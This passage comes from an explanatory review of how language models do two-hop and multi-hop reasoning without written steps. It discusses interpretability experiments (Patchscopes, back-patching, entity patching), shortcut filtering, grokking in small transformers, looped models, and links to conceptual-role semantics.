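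The figures for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, show how successes and failures differed.

| Average layer of first detection in Llama 3 8B | Questions answered correctly | Questions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity, at the end of the description | 8.9 (in 46% of cases) | 11.9 (in 46%) |
| Relevant information moving to the last token | 10.2 (in 78%) | 7.5 (in 83%) |
| Bridge entity, at the last token | 14.3 (in 37%) | 15.3 (in 25%) |
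| Correct answer, at the last token | 13.5 (in 74%) | 17.2 (in 40%) |

In the failures, the bridge entity was readable just as often, but it appeared three layers later, after information had started moving to the last token. Because these are averages over partly different questions, they don't trace any single run, but they suggest how a model could fail on a question such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is".

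Suppose the model can retrieve the fact that Lennon's wife was Yoko Ono only in layers 5 to 10. If the prompt is "The spouse of John Lennon is", those layers can retrieve it because Lennon's name is in the input. The two-hop prompt contains only the song's title. Through layer 7, both the vector at "*Imagine*" and the information that attention carries to the word "is" still concern the song. The vector comes to represent John Lennon at layer 12, and attention carries this to "is" at layer 15. A Patchscopes reading at either position would now give the right bridge entity. But layers 5 to 10 have already run, and a forward pass can't return to them. Layers 16 to 32 have to produce a word without the fact about his wife, so the model may answer with "John" or the name of another famous wife.

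The other models fit this account less well. The bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, though in Llama 2 7B the difference was only 0.2 layers. In Llama 2 13B and the smaller of two Pythia models, it appeared slightly earlier in failures. Only three models, including Llama 3 8B, started to move information before the average layer at which the bridge entity appeared.

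### Feeding a late state back

If lateness is the problem, inserting the late state into an earlier layer should help. Biran and colleagues call this back-patching. They run the model on a question and save the vector at one token from layer $\ell_s$. Then they run the same question again, insert the vector at the same token in an earlier layer $\ell_t$, and let the run continue. In the illustration, the vector for Lennon from layer 12 could go into layer 4, just before the layers that can supply his wife's name. This adds no outside information about the bridge entity, because the inserted vector comes from the model's own run on the same question.

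| Missed questions that some back-patch corrected | At the end of the description | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

A question counts as rescued if at least one pair of layers gives the right answer. There are almost 500 possible pairs in a model with 32 layers and more than 3,000 in one with 80. The rates therefore show that the model contains what it needs to answer, but someone who did not know the answer couldn't tell which pair to use. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions.

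As a control, they applied the same procedure to questions that the models had answered correctly, and all of the answers remained correct. This control is weak because here too a question counts as a success if just one pair of layers works, and moving a vector down by a single layer might change very little. The result therefore does not show that a typical back-patch is harmless. They also did not compare the rescue rates with those from hundreds of arbitrary disturbances, some of which might produce the right name by luck.

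The pattern of successes is better evidence, because chance would probably not produce it. In Llama 2 13B, patches at the last token worked best when they moved a vector from the upper layers to the lower ones, as one would expect if the second hop had started too late to finish in the remaining layers. Patches into the highest layers at the end of the description never worked.

A smaller experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took the vector at the end of a description such as "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and inserted it just before the description, so that the model could use it like a name when processing the rest of the question. On 46 questions whose hops Vicuna 13B could answer correctly on their own, accuracy rose from 20% to 50%, again with the best pair of layers for each question. The researchers also had to know where in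 the sentence the description began.

Between a third and two-thirds of the missed questions stayed wrong even with the best pair of layers, whichever token Biran and colleagues patched. Late resolution can explain some failures, but models must also fail in other ways.

### How later work changes the account

Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops and found that the answer can become readable before the bridge entities, although this did not happen in their averages for two-hop questions. The layer order reported in *Hopping Too Late* may therefore describe two-hop questions better than reasoning in general.

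Other studies trace the failure to training. In the small transformer of Zhang and colleagues, the lower layers formed a correct bridge state even on questions the model got wrong, but the upper layers could not use it because the second fact had appeared in training only on its own. This fits the late-resolution account if resolving the bridge entity late is harmful only when the remaining layers can't supply the second fact. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, closed the gap in a similar small model by changing how the training data presented single facts, so the gap is not inherent to the architecture.

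Zhang and colleagues also improved their model by turning it into a looped model. Looping does on every question what back-patching does for one chosen vector, without anyone having to pick the layers. Writing out the bridge entity has a similar effect, because a written "John Lennon" enters the next run at the first layer.

### Present in the model, absent from the inference

The mediation test requires the conclusion to depend on the intermediate state. In Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity from 46% of the questions the model answered correctly and from 46% of those it missed. Finding John Lennon in the activations would therefore not have helped a researcher predict whether the model would answer "Yoko Ono". In the missed questions where Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity, the model had the intermediate state but did not make the inference from it.

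Failing to decode the bridge entity also doesn't reliably predict a wrong answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that Llama 3 3B answered many questions correctly with no sign of the bridge entity in the logit lens. Across their tasks, how strongly the bridge entity appeared there explained only about 22% of the variation in accuracy.

None of these studies gives the rate at which models pass the mediation test. Yang and colleagues come closest because they altered the bridge representation, but their changes were tiny and they counted only the direction of the effect. When Biran and colleagues blocked attention from "*Imagine*" to the end of the prompt, they blocked information about both the song and the singer, so the loss of either could explain a changed answer. Measuring the rate would require suppressing only the bridge entity, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas, but on thousands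 of questions.

The rescued questions are an awkward case for conceptual-role semantics. Block counts the effects a state would have had in other circumstances as part of its role, and a state for John Lennon does lead to Yoko Ono when it is back-patched. He also allows two people to mean the same thing when one reaches a conclusion more slowly. A person who reasons slowly usually still reaches the conclusion, but a bridge entity that appears a few layers late in a single forward pass may never lead to it. One could say that the state has the right role but sometimes forms too late to play it, but the inference that would show this happens only when a researcher moves the state to an earlier layer.

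## Right answers that bypass the intermediate step

Biran and colleagues found that a model can represent the bridge entity and still miss the answer. A model can also answer correctly without using the bridge entity. In their work on shortcuts, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, so the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and many documents mention both her and the United States. A model that had only learned to associate the two would answer correctly without representing 1984.

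The mention of the Summer Olympics offers a second shortcut. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so it would be a sensible guess even if the question didn't name anyone. Both shortcuts would fail for an American born in 1992, when the Games were in Barcelona, because both would still favour the United States over Spain.

If a model took either shortcut, any state it had for 1984 would fail the mediation test on this question.

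### Removing questions that allow a shortcut

To measure two-hop reasoning without this help, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Developers rarely publish the text on which they train their leading models, so a check of this kind has to rely on public collections as a stand-in. The researchers also removed cases where a model might have guessed a common answer or matched part of a name. (A question about the state that is home to the University of Texas, for instance, gives the state away.)

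They then measured latent composability, the share of the remaining questions that a model answers correctly, without writing the bridge entity, when it knows both facts:

$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{\text{both hops right and the two-hop answer right}}{\text{both hops right}}.$$

On any one set of questions, this is 100% minus the compositionality gap.

The best models reached about 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Missing facts can't explain the difference, because the measure counts only questions for which the model had both facts. Models also did much better when they could write out their reasoning. Years may be difficult partly because they are numbers. Swapping number words never worked in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that models may represent numbers differently from countries. However, those swaps involved small numbers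 that the prompts named directly.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues also found that models formed a readable representation of the bridge entity more often on the kinds of question with higher composability. This is compatible with the result in Llama 3 8B, where the bridge entity was readable in 46% of both correct and missed questions, because the first result compares kinds of question and the second compares right and wrong answers. A readable bridge entity can be more common for countries than for years and still fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a given set of questions.

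The filter can exclude questions that a model answers partly through the intermediate step. It would exclude the Dallas prompt because "Dallas" and "Austin" appear together in many documents, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku uses Texas there alongside its direct path from Dallas to Austin. Exclusion shows only that a shortcut was possible. Latent composability therefore measures what a model can do without shortcuts, not how often it relies on them in ordinary use. The filter also favours obscure pairings, which may be harder to combine for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

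A stricter control is to teach a model invented facts, which cannot have appeared together in its earlier training, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) does. But a model may store facts learned in brief extra training differently from facts that appeared in thousands of its training documents.

### Recent models without written reasoning

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, used only facts that models already know and paired them in unnatural ways. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, but few documents are likely to mention Tesla and radon together. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided descriptions so familiar that a model may treat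 them as names, such as "the 17th US president" for Andrew Johnson.

The models had to answer immediately. In some runs, the prompt included a count from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler gave the models more token positions to compute with but no information about the answer.

| Correct answers | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
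| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Missing knowledge explains few of the errors, at least in Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning.

Many of the bridge entities here are numbers, so Gemini's 60% suggests that newer models have improved considerably on numerical bridges, which earlier models handled poorly. The tests are too different to compare this figure directly with the 5% for years. The Gemini figures are also less certain than the others, because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt instead started the model's answer for it and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning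 substantially inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. Both models date from 2025, and more capable models have been released since.

Filler adds positions, but it doesn't lengthen the longest possible chain of steps, because information can pass from one position to a later one only by moving up through the layers. Given the filler result, some failures must therefore have a cause other than running out of layers, one that extra parallel computation can fix.

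In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 could usually give the sum of two recalled numbers as an answer, but it could rarely use such a sum as a premise within a forward pass. It added two recalled numbers, such as an age at death and an atomic number, with 85.7% accuracy. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was a similar sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. For example, Euler died at 76 and a cube has six faces, which makes 82, the atomic number of lead. Opus 4.5 failed to name lead in all 128 attempts, while Gemini with filler succeeded 80% of the time.

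Other recent tests also show that models can have the facts but fail to combine them. In *Omanic* (2026), accuracy on multi-hop questions reached only about 60% without written reasoning, even when the model had answered each single-hop part correctly. Putting the facts in the prompt rules out a failure of recall, but smaller models can still struggle. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then gave them three people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about one of the linked people. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 could follow two or three links perfectly when the prompt contained complete tables of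 the relevant facts and repeated the problem several times. That task requires only exact text matching, so it is much easier than recalling facts from the weights.

### An answer that becomes readable before the bridge

Liu and colleagues propose that a model's shallow layers recall a broad range of potentially relevant facts, and attention in the deeper layers selects the answer from among them. In the usual account, which they call hop-aligned, the model instead finds each bridge entity in turn as it moves up through the layers. On their account, shortcuts are harder to separate from two-step reasoning than the discussion so far has assumed, since it treated the two as separate, competing routes.

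Recall in this account has two forms. At a single token, successive MLP layers can retrieve one fact after another, much as in the hop-aligned picture. But the accumulating words of the question can also make a likely answer available at a later token, before the model has worked out the bridge entities. Liu and colleagues compare this early answer to an intuition, which can bias the final judgement without being part of the reasoning. They write the probability of the answer $e_n$ to a question $x$ as a sum over the paths $\pi$ that could lead to it:

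$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(e_n \mid \pi, x).$$

Suppose that, on the Dallas question, the path through Texas has a weight of 0.6 and yields "Austin" with probability 0.8, while direct recall has a weight of 0.4 and yields "Austin" with probability 0.7. The total probability of "Austin" is then 0.48 + 0.28 = 0.76. An answer is a shortcut when direct recall contributes most of this total. The equation is a way of organising the evidence, and the weights here are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

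To test the hop-aligned picture, Liu and colleagues used MQuAKE, a public collection of questions with up to four hops that lists every intermediate fact. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions where the model had correctly answered both the full question and all its parts. They used Patchscopes to record the first layer at which they could read each entity, both at the last token of the subject's name and at the last token of the question.

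| Average first layer | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two hops | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, three hops | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3, two hops | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3, three hops | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3, four hops | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. It is hard to reconcile with a strict chain, in which the first bridge must come before everything that follows from it. However, this is the only row of the results table in which the answer comes before the first bridge, though in some other rows it comes before a later bridge entity.

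On average, the answer to a two-hop question does not become readable before the intermediate entity, which fits the usual picture of the Dallas question. But among individual questions where both entities were readable in Llama 3, the answer came first in 37.2% of two-hop questions, 46.0% of three-hop questions and 69.8% of four-hop questions.

Some of these cases are probably noise. Patchscopes produces unreliable text from shallow layers, which may name a common country or city by accident. The measure is sensitive to such accidents because it records the earliest success. Suppose each of the first ten layers has an independent 5% chance of producing the right name by luck. Then 40% of questions would have at least one lucky success, and the first would come at about layer 5 on average, close to the figures in the table.

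Liu and colleagues addressed this problem by discarding the 90% of generated texts least similar to the question. The inversion remained, but the difference shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 when they filtered across the whole dataset, and to 0.78 when they filtered each question separately. But noise alone doesn't easily explain all the results. At the last token of the four-hop questions, the first bridge entity became readable at layer 19.43 on average, far later than the answer. Accidental mentions should have made both readable early, unless the answers tend to have much more common names.

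### Whether the early answer has any effect

Even if the early answer is real, higher layers may not use it, a problem that Zhang and colleagues note for bridge entities.

Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the subject's starting vector, saved the disturbed activations, and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. They measured each activation's importance by how much inserting it lowered the probability of the correct answer. In GPT-J, shallow activations at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject, and their effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, shallow activations at the last few tokens mattered much less than those at the subject.

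This is a problem for the account because Llama 3 is the model in which the answer appears before the first bridge, yet its shallow states at the end of the question have little influence on its output. In GPT-J those states have a strong influence, but on average the answer doesn't appear before the first bridge. The intervention also disturbs all the information about the subject in the activation, so even in GPT-J the effect may come from something other than an early answer. The results support the broader claim that weaker models rely more on what is available at the end of the question, but they don't show that the early appearance of the answer in Llama 3 affects its output.

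Disturbing attention at the last token in the deeper layers also had clear effects, which grew with the number of hops. This fits the second half of the account, in which attention selects the answer. But the hop-aligned explanation also requires attention to carry information to the end of the question, so the result does little to distinguish between the two.

Biran and colleagues attributed the success of back-patching to a bridge entity that had formed too late, whereas Liu and colleagues suggest that back-patching strengthens a recall of the answer that was too weak. An experimenter could test these explanations by back-patching only vectors in which the bridge entity is readable and the answer is not. If this still corrected wrong answers, the model would have to be deriving the answer from the bridge entity.

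### Several candidates at once

A model might also use the intermediate step without narrowing it to a single bridge entity. In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) asked Llama 2 13B for the first letter of the colour of a common banana. In the middle layers, the logit lens showed "yellow" along with other colours, such as brown and green. The last layer then ranked the corresponding letters in a similar order. They propose that the first hop produces a range of candidates and the second hop operates on all of them in parallel.

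Field's version of conceptual-role semantics, with its degrees of belief, describes the same kind of reasoning. The woman who gave Texas a probability of 0.6 as the state containing Lubbock, and Oklahoma the rest, did not have to choose between them before judging whether Austin was the capital of Lubbock's state:

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.54.$$

Shalev and colleagues tested for something similar with a linear model. If $\vec{A}_1$ lists the scores of the candidate bridge entities in a middle layer, and $\vec{A}_2$ the scores of the possible answers in the last layer, they looked for a matrix $Q_2$ such that

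$$\vec{A}_2 \approx Q_2 \vec{A}_1.$$

The matrix depends on the second hop and not on the subject, so one matrix should turn countries into capitals for every person in the dataset. (The scores are logits, which can be negative and don't add up to 1, so this is only an analogy with Field's probabilities.)

The researchers used 6,547 prompts about celebrities' birthplaces, with 117 countries as candidates and 14 kinds of final question. In the four models they tested, the country scores from about two-thirds of the way through onward predicted, on average, more than half of the variance in the answer scores. For the first digit of a country's calling code, the figure reached 86% in Llama 2 13B. On average, the countries' middle-layer scores predicted the final answer scores better than the answers' own middle-layer scores did.

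These are correlations, and Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test causality. A celebrity's name could activate both a country and its capital without either affecting the other. The questions come from Compositional Celebrities, the dataset Press and colleagues used to measure the compositionality gap. This is a serious possibility because Yang, Kassner and colleagues judged about 85% of that dataset open to shortcuts.

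The tests with invented people partly answer this objection. A made-up name cannot have appeared with any country in training, yet matrices fitted to real celebrities still explained over 30% of the variance on average, and 61% for calling codes in Llama 2 13B. However, the names may provide clues. An Italian-sounding surname could make a model favour both "Italy" and the digit 3, the start of Italy's calling code, without inferring one from the other. To rule this out, a researcher would have to raise the score of one candidate inside the model and check whether the score of the matching answer also rises. The method also can't be applied to years, because it needs a single token for each candidate.

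If several candidates contribute, experiments that target only one can mislead. Suppressing "yellow" might leave "brown" and "green" active, and the model would then answer using those. A researcher who expected the answer to vanish could mistake this for a shortcut, although the answer still depends on an intermediate colour.

### Order and dependence

None of the theories of conceptual role discussed here requires a premise to come to mind before its conclusion. Suppose a woman hears the Dallas question and "Austin" occurs to her at once. She then remembers that Dallas is in Texas, checks that Austin is the capital of Texas, and gives that answer. If she would have changed her answer had she remembered Dallas as being in another state, then her answer depends on the premise about Dallas, even though "Austin" came to mind first. Similarly, in Block's example of Felix the cat, the question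 of whether Felix is an animal can start a search for the premise that he is a cat.

Inversion is therefore compatible with an inferential role if the final answer depends on the bridge entity. The early answer cannot depend on a bridge that forms only in a later layer, because information in a forward pass never moves from later layers to earlier ones. But the output comes from the last layer, so the bridge could still determine whether the early answer is kept. Parallel candidates are also compatible with an inferential role if changing their relative strengths would change the conclusion.

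If an answer depends on the bridge entity, the model has to represent that entity by the time the second hop uses it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) studied this in three models after researchers had changed some of their facts. For each question, it checked whether the bridge state resembled the new entity or the old one in the layers where the second hop reads it. With three of the methods for changing facts, the models answered 36 to 45% of questions correctly when the state resembled the new entity in most of those layers, and 14 to 24% otherwise. The correct answers in the second group may have come from another route, or from a bridge state that the comparison failed to recognise.

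Swapping the bridge entity in Llama 3 would directly test whether the final answer depends on it in the inverted cases. An experimenter could wait until the answer to a four-hop question is readable, replace the first bridge entity at a later layer, and see whether the final answer changes to match. If it did, the early answer would have been only a provisional guess. If it didn't, the swap might have come too late to matter, so the experimenter would have to repeat it at earlier layers before concluding that the model had taken a shortcut.

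## Facts that are learned separately and do not combine

Filtering out suspicious questions reduces the risk of a shortcut but does not eliminate it. Researchers have much more control over the test if they train a small transformer from scratch on invented facts than if they use a commercial model. They can choose which facts appear in combination during training and which appear only alone, then test the model on combinations that never appeared.

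### Generalising long after memorising

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) introduced the design that later experiments follow. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 facts, for 40,000 in all. The facts are bare triples of symbols, so a model can get information about them only from the training examples. An eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer learned to complete single facts, as well as two-hop facts, in which a subject and two relations lead to the final entity.

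For 5% of the single facts, the researchers left out every two-hop example that would use them, so the model learned these *isolated facts* only as single facts. The other 95% are *combined facts*, and the model saw some, but not all, of the two-hop facts that follow from them.

In one run, the training data contained 7.2 two-hop facts for each combined fact. After about 14,000 steps, the model had learned over 99% of its training data, but its accuracy on new two-hop questions about combined facts had never exceeded 9.2%, so it had mostly memorised its examples. The researchers kept training it on the same data, and accuracy on the new questions rose to nearly 100% after about 50 times as many steps. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. On questions that joined two isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

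To see what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues ran it with a different first relation, copied the layer-5 state at that relation into a normal run, and counted how often the answer changed. The answer depended very little on this state at the start of grokking and much more by the end. The model therefore moved from failing the mediation test towards passing it, although the logit lens showed the bridge entity in this state equally well throughout. The experiment counted any changed answer, whether or not it fitted the inserted entity, so it was not a substitution test.

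Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much the model has to store. To memorise, it needs every single fact and every two-hop fact from training. To combine, it needs only the single facts, plus a second copy, in the upper layers, of those it uses for second hops:

$$\text{memorising: } 40{,}000 + 273{,}600 = 313{,}600 \qquad \text{combining: at most } 2 \times 40{,}000 = 80{,}000.$$

The Texas table reduced storage in the same way on a small scale. Training also included weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero and so favours the solution that needs less storage. Stronger weight decay made grokking faster, as this explanation predicts. But storage is probably not the whole explanation. Combining facts should take less storage as soon as there is more than one two-hop fact for each single fact, but Zhang and colleagues interpret the experiments as showing a threshold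 of about 5.4.

The same reasoning explains the failure on isolated facts. An isolated fact never serves as a second hop in training, so storing a copy of it in the upper layers does not improve training performance.

Wang and colleagues also found that a model could combine isolated facts when the task was comparison. They taught it the values of various attributes, such as age, and trained it to compare pairs of entities. After grokking, it could also compare entities whose ages had appeared in training only as isolated facts. The lower layers look up both ages at the same time, at different positions, and the upper layers compare them, so one copy of each fact is enough.

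In a harder version, the training data never stated the ages of some entities and only compared them with others. Someone older than a 24-year-old and younger than a 26-year-old, for example, must be 25. The model correctly answered 99.3% of questions comparing two such entities, against 33.3% for guessing, and it had inferred most of their ages. Transformers can therefore combine facts in ways absent from their training. They have difficulty here with chains, where each lookup depends on the result of the previous one.

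### Four kinds of question

Wang and colleagues tested isolated facts only paired with each other, so either the first hop or the second could have caused the failure. To separate these possibilities, Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model for 3.5 million steps on data of the same design and tested it on all four arrangements of combined and isolated facts.

Their data consist of symbols, but names make an example easier to follow. Suppose a model learns four facts about Oren. The combined facts are that Mira's teacher is Oren and that Oren's home town is Pell. The isolated facts are that Tavi's landlord is Oren and that Oren's rival is Sana. The four facts together give four new two-hop questions.

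| Question | First fact | Second fact | Correct answer | Accuracy on such questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the home town of Mira's teacher? | Combined | Combined | Pell | About 100% |
| What is the home town of Tavi's landlord? | Isolated | Combined | Pell | Over 80% |
| Who is the rival of Mira's teacher? | Combined | Isolated | Sana | Almost 0% |
| Who is the rival of Tavi's landlord? | Isolated | Isolated | Sana | Almost 0% |

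The model succeeds when the second fact has already served as a second hop in training, and fails otherwise. How the model learned the first fact has little effect on final accuracy, although accuracy on the home town of Tavi's landlord rises much later in training than accuracy on the home town of Mira's teacher.

The model completes "Mira's teacher is" with "Oren" and "Oren's rival is" with "Sana", yet it cannot name the rival of Mira's teacher, so missing facts do not explain the failures. A person who knew both facts would rarely have this trouble, and would certainly not need to practise using the fact about Oren's rival in other two-step questions first.

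### The same entity from a different fact

Zhang and colleagues used entity patching to find out why an isolated first fact still works. Suppose Lena's boss is also Oren, and the model has learned in training that the home town of Lena's boss is Pell. The researchers run the model on that question and pause at layer 5, where the state at "boss" represents Oren. They replace this state with the one the model forms when it works out who Mira's teacher or Tavi's landlord is, then let the run continue. If the model still answers "Pell", a state formed from one description of Oren can replace a state formed from another in this inference.

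This is a direct version of the many-premises test, and it is fair because the model can name Oren when asked about each description separately.

The model came to pass the many-premises test in stages. Early in training, a state from another fact usually led to a wrong answer, so the model evidently had one pattern for Oren as Lena's boss and another for Oren as Mira's teacher. The success rate for states from combined facts then rose, at about the time the model began to answer new questions that joined combined facts. The rate for states from isolated facts rose later, together with accuracy on questions whose first fact was isolated.

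If the state for Tavi's landlord can replace the state for Lena's boss and still lead to Pell, the model has nearly everything it needs to answer the question about the home town of Tavi's landlord. Patching success and generalisation should therefore rise together almost by definition, so it would be too strong to say that the shared state *explains* the generalisation. Entity patching still shows that the model uses a common state rather than a separate route for each description, but only for conclusions that the model had already learned to draw from a bridge entity, such as Oren's home town.

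Zhang and colleagues also examined what makes two entities' states similar. They averaged each entity's layer-5 states and compared all the pairs. Two entities had more similar states when they shared more of the entities and relations that lead to them, and when they shared more of the entities that their own facts lead to. Sharing the same *types* of outgoing relation made almost no difference.

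In this model, the geometry of the states partly follows both members of Block's ordered pair. The evidence is correlational, and few pairs of entities had much in common, but it fits his suggestion that sameness of meaning comes in degrees.

### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

The results on the four kinds of question indicate that the problem is the second hop. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to what each part of the network learns from a single fact.

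When the model learns "Oren's rival is Sana", the word "Oren" is in the input. The lower layers can combine it with "rival" and reach a state for Sana by about layer 5. The upper layers then only need to turn that state into the output "Sana", so training on this single fact does not teach them to retrieve Sana from "Oren" and "rival".

When the model is asked about Mira's teacher's rival, the lower layers identify the teacher as Oren. Only the upper layers remain to look up his rival, and that fact isn't stored there. His home town, Pell, is stored there because two-hop training examples required the model to get from an inferred Oren to Pell.

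Wang and colleagues found that the bridge entity also appears at the usual layer on questions that join two isolated facts, whereas Biran and colleagues describe cases in which it appears late.

Two experiments support this diagnosis. In one, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear map from the layer-5 state at the relation to the final state at the same position. The fit was nearly perfect for single facts, as expected if the upper layers only convert an entity that has already been found into an output. It was much worse for two-hop questions, which suggests that the upper layers were still doing something more complicated.

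They also blocked attention over three layers at a time. On single facts, the model relied on attention to the subject in the lower layers, and blocking that attention in layers 6 to 8 did little harm. On two-hop questions, blocking attention to the bridge entity's position had almost no effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8.

Zhang and colleagues say that the upper layers learned to map representations to outputs and not to reason over them. This is easy to misread, because the same layers do reason from a bridge entity when the second fact is a combined one. They cannot do so for the other 5% of facts. Wang and colleagues say that the upper layers have no copy of those facts, which means much the same thing but fits the partial success better.

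In a further experiment to test the diagnosis, the researchers collected layer-5 states for entities and relations from two-hop training examples. They fed pairs of these states, such as an inferred Oren with "rival", into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to answer "Sana". They interleaved this with ordinary training, but never gave the model a two-hop question that used an isolated fact. Accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question the model had failed. This result also follows from Wang and colleagues' explanation, since the extra training writes the isolated facts into the upper layers.

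### Running the same layers twice

A simpler fix is to give both halves of the network the same weights. Zhang and colleagues trained a looped model in which layers 1 to 4 run a second time as layers 5 to 8. Anything those layers learn about Oren's rival from the single fact is then also available on the second pass. Wang and colleagues tried a similar scheme in 2024 and found that it let a model join isolated facts, though the model learned to do this much more slowly than with combined ones.

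The layers learned the fact from an input that named Oren, so sharing weights only helps if the inferred state for Oren resembles that input on the second pass. Zhang and colleagues measured this resemblance by comparing the layer-5 state of an inferred entity with the layer-1 state of the same entity when the text names it. The average cosine similarity was about zero (−0.003) in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped model.

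| Facts joined | Looped GPT, symbols | Looped Llama, symbols | Looped GPT, real facts | Looped Llama, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, then combined | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Isolated, then combined | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Combined, then isolated | 97% | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| Isolated, then isolated | 84% | 54% | 66% | 62% |

(For the looped GPT model on symbols, an appendix to the paper gives lower figures of 80% for isolated-then-combined questions and 60% for questions that join two isolated facts.)

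The real facts come from Wikidata and are written in natural language. Zhang and colleagues chose a dense part of the database, centred on 100 well-connected people, to again supply 7.2 two-hop facts for each combined fact. Ordinary collections are far sparser. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Abramov and colleagues that found a ratio of about 0.5 in the facts behind a public set of multi-hop questions. They give no scores for an ordinary model on the Wikidata facts, so the size of the improvement there is unknown.

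An attempt to get the same benefit without shared weights shows that a model needs both the facts in its upper layers and intermediate states that those layers can use. The researchers kept ordinary layers but also trained the upper four on single facts, using the entities' initial vectors as input. The model then answered nearly all combined-then-isolated questions, such as the one about Mira's teacher's rival. But accuracy on isolated-then-combined questions, such as the one about Tavi's landlord's home town, fell from over 80% to about 6%. The upper layers now stored every fact, but they could no longer use the states the model formed from isolated first facts.

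A model avoids both problems when it writes out the intermediate answer, called the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues in which a model trained to do this correctly answered nearly 100% of questions that combine two isolated facts.

### Invented facts in large language models

Results from small models trained on symbols may not hold for models trained on much of the internet. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes similar experiments on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

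The researchers invented 693 sets of facts about married couples. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 sets, they trained the models on both the single facts and the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the single facts and kept the two-hop questions for the test. Each question appeared in 30 wordings so that the models would learn the fact rather than a particular sentence.

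All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they didn't, their accuracy on the 243 test questions was no better than chance. The two open models also assigned almost the same probability to the correct city as to a random city from the other test answers, so they were not close to the right answers either.

Two further experiments on Llama tested explanations for this failure. If the model stored the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, it could not use them in order. The researchers therefore trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but this did not help. (If storage order were the only obstacle, facts scattered at random across the layers would already be in the right order about half the time.) They then added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing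 the bridge entity at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not the test questions, and accuracy stayed at chance.

The result changed when one of the facts was real. The researchers taught Llama facts that linked invented people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, which requires knowing that Martin Odersky created Scala. The test covered 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question.

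| Question | Average accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|
| Invented first fact alone | Over 99% |
| Real second fact alone | About 65% |
| Both, without written reasoning | About 20% |

No training document can have connected Nadia with Odersky. A surname such as Virtanen might hint at Finland, which may allow a shortcut on some questions about countries, but it does not hint at a programming language. Llama knew only about 65% of the second facts, so its 20% is roughly a third of the questions it could be expected to answer. The researchers did not run this version on GPT-4o, and its failure with two invented facts is weak evidence of what it could do with one.

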